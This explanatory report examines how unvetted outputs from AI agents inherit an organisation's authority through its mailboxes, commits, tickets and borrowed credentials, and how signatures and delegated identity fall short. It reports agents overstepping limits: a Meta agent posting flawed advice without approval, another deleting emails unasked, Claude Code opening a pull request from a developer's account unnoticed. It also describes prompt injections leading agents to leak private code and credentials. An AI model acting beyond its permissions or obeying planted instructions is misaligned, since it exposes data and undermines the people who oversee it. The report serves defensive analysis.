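# How documents and code produced by AI agents gain an organisation's authority without being vetted

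## Background: names, credentials and checks

An AI agent is a system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks with little or no human action between steps. Organisations use agents to draft reports, change software, answer customers and file requests, and much of this work goes out under the organisation's name. Readers tend to trust it as they would anything else from that organisation, because the name used to imply that somebody competent had checked the contents. If nobody has, the work has inherited authority, meaning that people rely on it because of the name or account attached to it and not because somebody checked it. The problem is older than computers, since clerks used to send unread letters on headed paper, but agents have changed its scale. The available technical remedies, such as digital signatures, watermarks and labels, address different problems.

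### How an agent's work gets out

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. A language model, a program that produces text in response to text, receives a task and produces a plan. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into an action, such as running a search or saving a file, and feeds the result back to the model as new text. The model then produces the next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent because it has no such loop. The harness may include checkpoints where the loop waits for a person's approval, but whoever sets up the agent can leave them out.

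*Output* is the general word for anything an agent produces that others may use. When an agent writes a report, the model requests documents, the harness fetches them, the model drafts the text and the harness saves it to a shared folder or a website. To send an email, the harness passes an address and a text to the mail server while logged in to a mailbox that the organisation has connected, so the recipient sees that mailbox's usual sender line. The harness opens a ticket in much the same way, but usually presents an access token, which is a string of characters that stands in for a password. Mailboxes and tokens are both *credentials*, which let a system act as a given person or organisation.

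Software has its own vocabulary for this traffic, most of it familiar from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and exchange code. In terms close to those that GitHub uses in its glossary:

- A *commit* is a saved change to a file or set of files, with a record of who made it and when.
- A *pull request* is a proposal to change a project, which the project's collaborators accept or reject.
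- A *merge* applies the changes from one version of the project to another, usually the main one.
- A *ticket* is a record of a fault or a request in a tracking system; on GitHub it goes by the name "issue".

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how a developer can assign an issue to Copilot, the company's coding agent. The agent works in a temporary computing environment, where it explores the code, edits it on a separate branch (a parallel version of the project), runs the automated tests and writes the commit messages. It can also open the pull request. An organisation can set the agent to start on a schedule or whenever somebody opens an issue, without a developer assigning the work.

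Programmers have taken up coding agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of these agents, such as co-author lines on commits, and estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% of the projects had adopted one. Commits made with an agent's help were also larger than those by human developers alone, which gives reviewers more to read per commit. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, some 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Those figures come from GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They don't measure how good the code was or how closely anyone read it.

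Outside software, the picture is patchier. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026. They found that firms commonly used agents internally for coding, research and scheduling, where a person could review the result or a program could test it. Firms also commonly set tight limits on agents that dealt with customers, because a mistake there would damage the firm's reputation. So firms do see the danger, but being able to review an output doesn't mean anyone has done so, and an internal research note can circulate widely without anyone having read it properly.

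### Why readers rely on a name

Readers of a manufacturer's safety notice rarely have the laboratory, records or training to check it. Like anyone who takes another's word, they depend on the reliability and sincerity of people who are often strangers. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the "Vulnerability problem". Plato and Locke both ranked testimony low because of it.

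*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it can be rational to rely on evidence that only someone else has. Suppose that A has evidence for a claim and B has none. Hardwig argued that B can still rationally believe the claim if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe it. B then has evidence that A has conducted the inquiry the claim requires, but learning this doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself. The chain can be longer, with B trusting C's opinion of A, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence. To the objection that a responsible person ought to think for herself, Hardwig replied that anyone who always did so would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, because there is far more relevant evidence than one person can master.

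Hardwig was writing about individual experts. Someone reading a company's document usually knows none of the people involved and relies on the company to have assigned a suitable person. *Institutional authority* is this readiness to rely on something because of the organisation behind it. Such reliance has always had some basis, because an organisation hires people for their competence, has some of them review the work of others, can be made to pay for its errors in court, and has a reputation to lose.

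Economists have explained how liability and reputation help trade survive when buyers cannot judge quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, pointed to guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, licences, which certify a level of skill, and brand names, which let a disappointed buyer retaliate by buying elsewhere. Klein, in *Brand Names*, describes a brand as collateral that the company puts at stake with every sale. When benzene turned up in some of Perrier's water in 1990, demand fell and the company spent heavily to win it back. Klein also cites the Soviet Union, which abolished brand names after 1917 and later had to require "production marks" on goods, because factories had no reason to keep quality up when buyers could not identify them.

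These incentives work on people. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent. They still affect the managers who deploy it, who may insist on a check for that reason, so an organisation's name keeps some of its value even when it uses agents. But Klein's mechanism also needs a customer who notices the defect and knows whom to blame. Customers are more likely to do both when bottled water contains benzene than when a market study has a wrong figure on page nine.

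Slow writing was also an unplanned safeguard. A person who spent a week on a report had at least read it, and an office could issue only as many reports as its staff had time to write. Readers could also learn something from the effort a document showed. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. Before language models were widely used, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted who would finish the job. After the models spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers in it hired workers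 from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Job applications differ from company reports, and the hiring figures come from a model, but the Freelancer.com data show that readers lost a cue they had good reason to use.

Checking work has not become easier as quickly as producing it has. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects figures from scientific publishing. The publisher Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up from 3.5 million the year before. On one large submission system, the share of review invitations that scholars accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. (Not all of this is due to AI, and a lower acceptance rate can go with a larger pool of reviewers.) Achim also presents a mathematical model of a journal whose editor can see how ambitious a submission is, but not how good the researcher is.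 Ambition is a useful sign of quality as long as weaker researchers find it hard to imitate, and it becomes easier to imitate as papers become easier to produce. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if the editor makes the best possible use of the reviewers, who offer less time because their reading achieves less. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would do no harm and might help. The result therefore depends on whether a checker can tell which texts are worth hours of reading before starting on them. Organisations that issue agents' reports face a similar choice about what to check, often without an editor.

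### Four questions about any output

A reader who wonders how far to trust a document, a commit or an email can ask:

1. Who or what made this?
2. In whose name was it issued?
3. Has it been altered since?
4. Has anyone competent checked it?

In this report, a document or piece of code has been checked, or *vetted*, if someone able to find errors examined its content before release and was free to reject it. A glance at the layout does not count, and neither does approval by someone who could not have refused.

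In an invented example, a company called Tarn Valves told its customers in a one-page memo that its new seal withstands water at up to 80 °C. An agent had drafted the memo overnight from the test records, put the chief engineer's name at the foot and sent it from the engineering department's mailbox while the chief engineer was asleep. The agent had copied the figure from the wrong row, and the true limit is 60 °C. Every customer received the file unaltered, from the company's real address.

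Other versions of the story give other combinations of answers:

| What happened | Maker | Name on it | Altered since? | Vetted? | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends its own draft | Agent | Tarn Valves | No | No | 80, wrong |
| An engineer checks the draft against the records and corrects it | Agent and engineer | Tarn Valves | No | Yes | 60, right |
| The engineer writes and a colleague vets the memo, but a distributor retypes it badly | Engineer | Tarn Valves | Yes | Yes, before the change | 80, wrong |
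| A fraudster copies the letterhead and guesses well | Outsider | Tarn Valves, falsely | No | No | 60, right |

The last column, on truth, is separate from the questions because their answers don't determine whether a memo is correct. Vetting makes a correct figure more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and a forged memo can still be right. Knowing that an AI helped write a memo doesn't tell us whether it is correct either, since the agent contributed to both the worst memo from Tarn's own mailbox and a sound one.

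In practice, it can be hard to establish who or what produced a document or piece of code. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. The others run agents on shared keys or human staff's credentials, so work logged under an engineer's account may have been done by the engineer or by an agent.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

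Cryptography offers good tools for checking whether a file has changed and which key its sender held. We can show how they work using the memo's central claim, shortened to "MAX 80".

A *hash* is a short number that a fixed recipe computes from a text of any length. A toy recipe might replace each letter with its place in the alphabet, add these numbers to the digits in the text, divide the total by 33 and keep the remainder. For "MAX 80", the total is 13 + 1 + 24 + 8 + 0 = 46, so the hash is 13. If someone changes the text to "MAX 90", the hash becomes 14, which reveals the change. But it is easy to find another text with the same hash, such as "MAX 71". Real recipes produce far longer numbers, and their designers aim to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. GitHub identifies each commit by a 40-character hash.

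A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can change the text and compute a new hash. To prevent this, Tarn needs a *key pair*, which is two matching numbers. It keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). In this example, the private key is 3 and the public key is 7, and both are used with the number 33. To sign the text, Tarn raises the hash, 13, to the power of the private key. This gives 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 33. Tarn sends the 19 with the text as its *digital signature*.

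To verify the signature, a customer first computes the hash of the text she received and gets 13. Then she raises the signature, 19, to the power of the public key, 7, divides the result by 33 and gets a remainder of 13. The two numbers match, so the text is the one that the holder of the private key signed. If someone had changed the 80 to 90 on the way, she would have got 14 from the text and 13 from the signature. The method works because raising a number to the third power and then to the seventh is the same as raising it to the twenty-first, and any whole number below 33, raised to the twenty-first power and divided by 33, leaves itself as the remainder.

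This is a small-scale version of RSA, one of several signature schemes in use. The private key stays secret because the shared number is hard to split into its prime factors. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, but a typical modern key uses a number with more than 600 digits.

The customer still has to know that the public key is Tarn's and not an impostor's. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name. Her computer came with the public keys of several certificate authorities, so it can verify the certificate and then the memo. The authority confirms that the applicant controls the name, but it has no access to Tarn's test records. Signing the memo takes only the private key and some arithmetic, so an agent with access to the key can do it as well as the chief engineer can.

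## Inherited authority: a definition and its hard cases

The customers who trusted the Tarn Valves memo behaved reasonably. The 80 °C figure came from the company's own mailbox, and they assumed that an engineer had compared it with the test records. What went wrong can be defined more exactly. An output has inherited authority for a given reader if three conditions hold:

1. The reader relies on the output, by acting on it or repeating it as fact.
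2. The reliance rests on an organisation's name or on one of its credentials.
3. The vetting that the name implies did not take place.

The definition is relative to a reader because the same memo can meet the conditions for one person and not for another. It meets all three for a customer who runs hot water through the seal because Tarn approved it, but not for a rival manufacturer who has her own evidence from testing the seal in her laboratory.

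We can apply the second condition by imagining the same text without the name. If the customer would have run the water at 80 °C after reading the text in an anonymous note, Tarn's name made no difference. Often the name is one of several reasons a reader acts on a text, so the condition can hold to a degree.

The third condition depends on the kind of output. A manufacturer's safety notice implies that an engineer checked the limits, while a post on a staff forum may imply only that a colleague thought it was right. The standard is what an informed reader would expect from that organisation for that kind of output, given any notice attached to it.

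Truth is not among the conditions: an unchecked memo with the right figure would have had inherited authority too.

### Forgery, error, automation bias and the confused deputy

A forger uses an organisation's name without any right to it, like the fraudster who copied Tarn's letterhead. Tarn can disown the forged memo more easily than the agent's memo, because Tarn itself connected the agent to the mailbox. Stronger checks on senders would stop the fraudster's memo but not the agent's.

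Ordinary error is different again. Suppose an engineer compares the memo with the records and misreads the same row. The customers get the wrong figure, but the engineer did make the check they were counting on. Even careful checkers miss things, and readers can allow for that if they know roughly how often it happens.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much because a machine produced it. Tarn's customers could not have shown it, since they thought the chief engineer had written the memo. But automation bias inside an organisation can produce inherited authority outside it. For example, if an engineer at Tarn trusts the agent because it is usually right, and approves its drafts without opening the records, her customers then trust those drafts because they trust Tarn.

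The confused deputy is a problem from computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form that a computer can run. Its operators had given it permission to write files in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system allowed the request because it came from the compiler, and the company lost its billing data.

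According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given request. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who has to supply a capability for a file can't direct the compiler to one she has no permission to use.

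Agents are prone to the same confusion because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. A supplier could hide a line in a data sheet telling Tarn's agent to announce a limit of 80 °C. If the agent obeyed, the supplier would have used Tarn's mailbox, much as the user used the compiler's permissions. The memo would also have inherited authority, since nobody checked it. In the original story, though, nobody tricked the agent. It had permission to send memos and sent a bad one, so capabilities would not have prevented the error.

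### A rule for mixing trusted and untrusted data

Security researchers have a formal way to describe the missing vetting. At a time when military computer security was mostly about stopping secrets from leaking out, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) dealt with the reverse danger, that bad data might get in and corrupt good data.

In his model, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, which expresses how far people may trust it. One version of the model, the low-water mark policy, has a simple rule for what happens when a program reads something:

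new level of program = the lower of (its old level, the level of what it read)

The program may then write only to places at or below its new level. So an output is no more trustworthy than the least trusted thing that went into it, including the program that made it.

Suppose Tarn uses levels from 1 to 3. The test records are at 3, and so are notices to customers. The agent, which sometimes copies from the wrong row, is at 1. The memo takes the lower of the agent's level and the records' level, so it is at 1 however good the records were. A memo from a more reliable agent, rated 2, would also be at 1 if that agent consulted an anonymous web page rated 1 as well as the records.

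Under this rule levels can fall but never rise. A business could hardly run that way, because most of its data starts as something a person typed. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes how firms let such data into their trusted records. The data must go through a procedure that someone has certified, which either turns it into valid data or rejects it. Clark and Wilson also separated duties, so that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. The procedure can be a program, but it raises the level only for what it tests. For example, a program that checks whether dates exist will reject 31 June but accept a real date that is wrong for the record.

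At Tarn, an engineer can raise the memo from 1 to 3 if she compares it with the records and is free to discard it. If she then signs a statement that she has checked the memo and stands behind it, that statement is an *endorsement*.

In these terms, a document or piece of code has inherited authority when people treat it as being at a higher level than anyone has raised it to. The memo was at level 1 when the agent finished it, and the customers treated it as level 3, although all that had happened in between was that it was sent. By connecting the agent to the mailbox, Tarn had let a low-level program write to a high-level place, which Biba's rule forbids.

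Few organisations could follow the rule strictly. An agent that reads the open web immediately drops to the lowest level, as does everything it writes afterwards, including the good work. Staff would have to upgrade nearly all of it by hand, and people who must approve everything may well stop reading what they approve. The model is more useful for finding where a check is missing than for making that check practical.

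### A forum post at Meta

In March 2026, an agent's advice led to a security incident at Meta. The Information broke the story, having seen internal messages and an incident report. A software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was meant only for the engineer.

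The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, Meta staff could reach company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

Meta replied that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question. Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread showed, and that other checks would have prevented the problem. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. The advice was not the only cause. Meta's internal report referred to additional issues, which Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions but could not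 specify.

The first condition clearly holds, since the employee acted on the post. The second is harder to judge because it depends partly on whose name the answer was posted under, and The Verge, The Decoder and Engadget do not report whether the agent used the engineer's account or its own.

If the agent posted from the engineer's account, the colleague could reasonably have thought that the engineer had read the answer and considered it fit to post. The footer identifying the answer as machine-written would not have corrected that impression, because a person could still have approved it. If the agent had its own account, the colleague was mostly trusting the machine, perhaps with extra confidence because Meta had supplied it. That would be closer to automation bias, and this reading fits Clayton's description better.

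The third condition is also in doubt. Nobody checked the answer before it went up, but people often post half-formed ideas on staff forums, so it isn't obvious that a post implies a check. The Verge reasonably points out that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it, and notes that nobody knows whether the engineer meant to post the answer. On the published facts, this is only a possible case of inherited authority.

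The incident does clearly show how an unchecked text can gain power that its author lacks. By Meta's account, the agent took no technical action itself. The colleague had the necessary access and used it on the agent's advice, so a low-level output reached a high-level system through a person. The fair part of Meta's defence is that the colleague was also the last person who could have checked the advice.

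Another incident at Meta, a month earlier, falls outside the definition. An employee asked an agent from OpenClaw, an open-source platform, to sort through her inbox, and it deleted emails without permission. The agent exceeded its instructions, but nobody relied on anything it had written.

### Research notes from the Cloud Security Alliance

Readers can judge what an organisation's name implies more easily when the organisation has spelled it out. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is an industry association that publishes guidance on keeping cloud computing secure. According to its *CSA Research* page, subject matter experts volunteer for working groups and produce the research. The CSA calls the results "vendor-neutral and consensus driven" and invites security professionals around the world to comment on drafts. A reader of this page has good grounds to expect that several competent people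 have gone through any piece of CSA research.

The CSA also issues "AI-assisted Rapid Research" notes. The PDF versions carry a notice that the notes have "not undergone official CSA review and approval processes". The web versions name a CSA initiative as the author, and one of them presents an interpretation of events as "CSA's reading", although the association has not officially reviewed the text.

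Whether such a note has inherited authority depends on how the reader came across it. Someone who reads the notice in the PDF knows that the usual review didn't happen. The third condition fails for that reader, because the name and the notice together don't imply vetting. Someone who reads the web text without seeing such a notice finds a CSA initiative named as the author and a view attributed to the CSA. If that reader relies on the note for those reasons, all three conditions hold.

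Quotation can also separate the text from the notice. Suppose a consultant reads the PDF, including the notice, and then writes in a client's report that "the CSA found" something. The client would be misled, even though the consultant was not. The consultant has in effect raised the note's level without checking it, and is more responsible for that than the CSA, which did attach a warning.

Two of the notes contain a disputed claim that a review might have caught. They discuss a May 2026 attack in which intruders released malicious software packages through the publishing system of TanStack, an open-source project. Both notes repeat the claim that the packages carried evidence of "Build Level 3", a grade for how well a build system resists tampering. SLSA, the project that defines the grades, says the system that built the packages did not meet the requirements for Level 3.

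SLSA attributes the mistake to "several reports", so it was circulating and human authors could have picked it up just as easily. It therefore proves nothing about AI. Still, a group of specialists would have had a good chance of noticing it, and people look for the CSA's name because they expect such a group to have been involved.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a similar arrangement on its website. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, contains a summary marked as AI-generated. A notice on the same page warns against reporting the information as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta described its in-house tool only as similar to OpenClaw. Anyone who reads both the entry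 and the notice has little excuse for treating the entry as an OECD finding. Someone who receives only one pasted sentence and the words "according to the OECD" has a better excuse, because they have not seen the notice.

### A blog post written with Claude

The SLSA post that corrected the "Build Level 3" claim ends with a disclosure that it "was written with assistance from Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Is the post another case of inherited authority?

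The post has not inherited authority if someone at the project who understood the grades read the draft and could have rejected it. The third condition then fails, regardless of Claude's part in the writing. If nobody did this, the post has inherited authority for everyone who takes it as the project's word, despite the disclosure. Disclosing AI assistance may make some readers more careful, but it may reassure others, since "assistance" suggests that a person was in charge. The word could cover anything from tidying grammar to writing the whole draft.

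The closing line names no reviewer, so a reader has to look for other signs of review. The post quotes the requirements for Level 3, explains which of them the attack violated and states that the scheme would not have covered the misconfiguration that let the attackers in. A knowledgeable editor would want all of this, but a capable model can write it without an editor, so it is weak evidence of review. A stronger reason to trust the post is that the project wrote the definitions, so it is hard to think of a better source on what Level 3 requires.

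AI had a part in both the CSA notes that repeated the wrong grade and the post that corrected it, so a reader who knew only that could not have told which to believe. A line naming a person who had checked the post would have been more useful than the line about Claude.

### What unvetted work does to an error rate

To illustrate how large the problem could be, suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation issues 1,000 outputs a year. An output has a 2% chance of containing a serious error if somebody vets it and a 15% chance if nobody does. The organisation used to vet everything, so its readers have learned to expect serious errors in 2% of outputs. It then brings in agents, and 40% of its outputs go out unvetted.

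The 600 vetted outputs contain 12 errors and the 400 unvetted ones contain 60. That makes 72 in 1,000, or

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%

while readers still expect 2%. The unvetted share doesn't have to be anywhere near 40% to matter. Each extra percentage point of unvetted work adds 0.13 points to the error rate, so the rate has already doubled to 4% when about 15% of the work goes out unvetted.

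A wrong expectation about the error rate does harm when it leads readers to skip a worthwhile check. Suppose that checking an output costs a reader $50 and finds any error, and that acting on an error costs $1,000. At an error rate of 2%, the expected loss from an unchecked output is $20, which is less than the cost of checking. At 7.2%, the expected loss is $72, so the check is worthwhile, but readers who still believe the rate is 2% will keep skipping it.

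For a reader who uses all 1,000 outputs, the costs come out like this:

| What the reader does | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | $0 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Checks everything | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Checks only the unvetted outputs | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |

The last option takes by far the least effort, but it is open only to readers who can tell which outputs nobody vetted, and all 1,000 carry the same name. Readers who learn about the 7.2% but can't tell which outputs they are will start to distrust the vetted ones too, even though those are as good as before. Akerlof's used-car buyers similarly could not pick out the good cars, so they would pay only what an average one was worth.

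The percentages are made up, and the real gap in error rates between vetted and unvetted work could be far smaller. If agents made serious errors in only 3% of unvetted outputs, the overall rate would be 2.4%. The definition would still apply, but the problem would hardly be worth fixing.

### Did a name ever guarantee vetting?

A sceptic could object that the third condition compares agents with a past that never existed. Managers have always signed letters they hadn't read, and plenty of reports went out after a reviewer looked at only the summary and the charts. If a name never guaranteed vetting, readers lose nothing when an agent's report goes out unvetted.

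The history is right, but readers need only a rough idea of how often things go wrong, not a guarantee. They get that idea from experience, which already includes the unread letters. Suppose the organisation in the example had always let 5% of its work go out unvetted. Its old error rate would have been 2.65% instead of 2%, and its readers would have learned to expect that rate. They would still not expect the rise to 7.2%. The objection lowers the standard that agents have to meet, and it shows that an organisation can fall short of its old standard gradually, without ever deciding to.

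The objection is stronger where an organisation's name implied very little checking. Nobody expects a company to have fact-checked every remark in its staff chat, so a bad tip from an agent there gains no authority from the company's name. Meta's forum may have been such a place. The objection is weakest against organisations that describe their review process in public, as the CSA does, because readers can hold them to the description.

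A harder version accepts that readers rely on names but denies that vetting is the reason. On this view, customers trust a manufacturer because it will have to pay if the product fails, and how it prevents failures is up to the manufacturer. Klein's account of brands as collateral lends this view some support. A company might calculate that compensating a few customers costs less than checking every memo, and a customer who is sure of full compensation has little to complain about.

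The third condition does not hold for such a customer, since the name implies payment and the customer receives it. But compensation, like Klein's mechanism, works only for customers who notice the defect and know whom to blame. Someone who relied on a free report may have no contract with the publisher to claim under.

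## Acting in an organisation's name: accounts, addresses and liability

An agent's output gets an organisation's name from whatever system sends or stores it. Mail servers, code repositories and ticket queues each attach the name in their own way after different checks, none of which tests whether the content is right.

### Email

Email's original design let any computer put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards make it harder to fake a domain, which is the part of an address after the @ sign. All three use the domain name system (DNS), a public directory in which only a domain's owner can publish entries about that domain.

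- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. Tarn Valves publishes its list in the DNS, and the recipient's server looks up whether the machine delivering the message is on it. SPF covers the return address for undeliverable mail, which readers seldom see, and not the "From" line.
- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature that Tarn's mail server adds to each outgoing message. The recipient's server finds the public key for verifying it in the DNS.
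- *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties the other two to what the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. Tarn can also ask recipients to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Tarn's agent sent its memo through Tarn's own server. The server was on the SPF list, it added a valid DKIM signature, and the domains matched, so the memo passed DMARC. It would have passed the same way if the chief engineer had typed it. If a fraudster put Tarn's domain in the "From" line but sent the message from his own server, the message would fail, because he has neither a listed server nor the private key.

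These checks are a form of *authentication*, establishing which account, key or domain something came from. DMARC authenticates only the domain. Tarn's mail server controls who may use the chief engineer's address, and her name at the foot of the memo is unauthenticated text.

Some groups try to keep agents out altogether. According to the minutes *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), a community group at W3C, the web standards body, banned all non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable individual. The ban relies on members' honesty, because a message an agent sends from a member's mailbox passes the same checks as one the member sends.

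### Commits

Git, the program underlying GitHub, stores two names with each commit: an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who saved it. Git copies both from settings on the computer, where anyone can type any name and email address. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows that the dates and the message are equally easy to invent. If the email address belongs to a GitHub account, GitHub links the commit to that account. Uploading a commit requires an account with access to the project, but the uploader and the named author can be different people.

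A coding agent on a developer's machine usually inherits the developer's settings, so it can act under the developer's name. In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote 338 lines of code for somebody else's project and opened a pull request from kody-w's account. The project merged it on 25 January 2026, and kody-w found out weeks later, when someone mentioned it. The pull request's description disclosed that Claude Code had generated the work, but the commit history and contributor list credited kody-w, who suspects that a human profile with real projects behind it helped win the maintainers' trust.

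Programmers can credit a second person by ending the commit message with "Co-authored-by:", a name and an email address. GitHub then displays both authors. But the credit isn't verified, so whoever writes the message can name anybody, even without that person's knowledge. A committer's signature can earn the commit a "Verified" badge on GitHub, but it doesn't show that the co-author agreed to anything. The line is also easy to leave out, so a person may have used an agent even if the commit doesn't credit one.

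### Tickets

A ticket gets much of its authority from the queue it sits in. Suppose an agent at Tarn reads customers' complaints and opens a ticket blaming some leaks on a bad batch of rubber. The agent sets the priority to "high", and the tracking system assigns the ticket to the engineer on duty. A production manager who looks at the queue the next morning sees a ticket number, a high priority and a colleague's name. He could easily conclude that somebody had judged the claim serious and that the engineer had accepted it, when she hasn't opened the ticket yet.

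Software may act on a ticket before anyone reads it. A high-priority ticket can set off alerts or hold up a shipment, and a new ticket can start another agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub project led an agent to read private projects and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's token covered every project its user could access. In a 2026 attack, a specially worded pull request title was enough to make several coding agents leak credentials. Attackers planted these texts, but an agent that misreads a complaint could also set another agent to work on a false claim.

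### Borrowed credentials and delegated identities

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's password, token or logged-in computer. *Back to the Future* (August 2026), by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern and criticises it for letting the agent impersonate the employee. Running an agent in a developer's account has the same effect and also gives it the developer's permissions. If several agents share a key, the log may not show whose agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared keys.

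An organisation can instead give the agent its own identity and record who delegated the task to it. GitHub does this with its Copilot agent. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that Copilot is listed as the author of its commits and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also linked to the agent's session logs, where a reviewer can look up why it made a change.

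The co-author line is more informative here than usual because a fixed rule ties it to whoever started the task. But anyone can type the same line into a commit, so a reader still has to know that the commit came from Copilot. The person named may also have assigned the task without reading the result.

| | Borrowed credentials | Own identity with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | The employee | The agent, and the employee it acted for |
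| Permissions | Usually everything the employee can do | Can be limited to the task |
| Stopping the agent | Can lock the employee out too | Leaves the employee's access alone |
| Whether anyone checked the content | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Many of the proposals for other systems build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without handing over their password. At Tarn, delegation could work like this:

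1. The chief engineer logs in and agrees that the agent may send mail to customers on her behalf until Friday.
2. Tarn's authorisation server issues a signed token that names her as the *subject* and the agent as the *actor*. The token also states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
3. The agent presents the token to the mail server, which verifies the signature, checks that the token covers the action and logs both names.

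*Delegated authority* of this kind has wide support. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) set out an early version based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. South (2025) argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that delegated authority should replace impersonation. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described recent research as having converged on delegated authority.

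Standards bodies have made less progress. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new ones. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and an IETF working group had adopted it by September 2026. In July, the IETF declined a separate request, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), although the subject got a session at a later meeting.

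NIST is still planning its own project. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

OAuth grants permission on behalf of one user, and South found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a whole team. Tarn's engineering mailbox belongs to a department, so it isn't obvious whose name should go in the token.

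### What an agent's identity proves

The token in the Tarn example proves that the chief engineer allowed the agent to send mail, but it would be just as valid on a memo with the wrong temperature. Otsuka and colleagues similarly write that the certificates that identify running programs authenticate "the container and not the content".

Some recent designs check more than an agent's certificate. The system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) also checks which model, tools and standing instructions the agent is running, and then whether each action is permitted. In a simulation with 14 kinds of attack, the full set of checks raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84%, and the system caught every attempt to swap the approved model for another. But the memo from Tarn's agent would have passed these checks, because the agent was the approved one, was following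 its approved instructions and had permission to send mail.

Ganesan's design comes closer to recording a check. Each request from an agent would carry two flags. The first would show whether the agent is acting within limits that a named person has signed, and the second whether a person approved this particular action. The second flag would include the approver's signature, so an auditor would at least know whom to ask. But the approver sees a summary of the action, such as "send memo to 400 customers", and can approve it without opening the test records. The NIST specialists also warn that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

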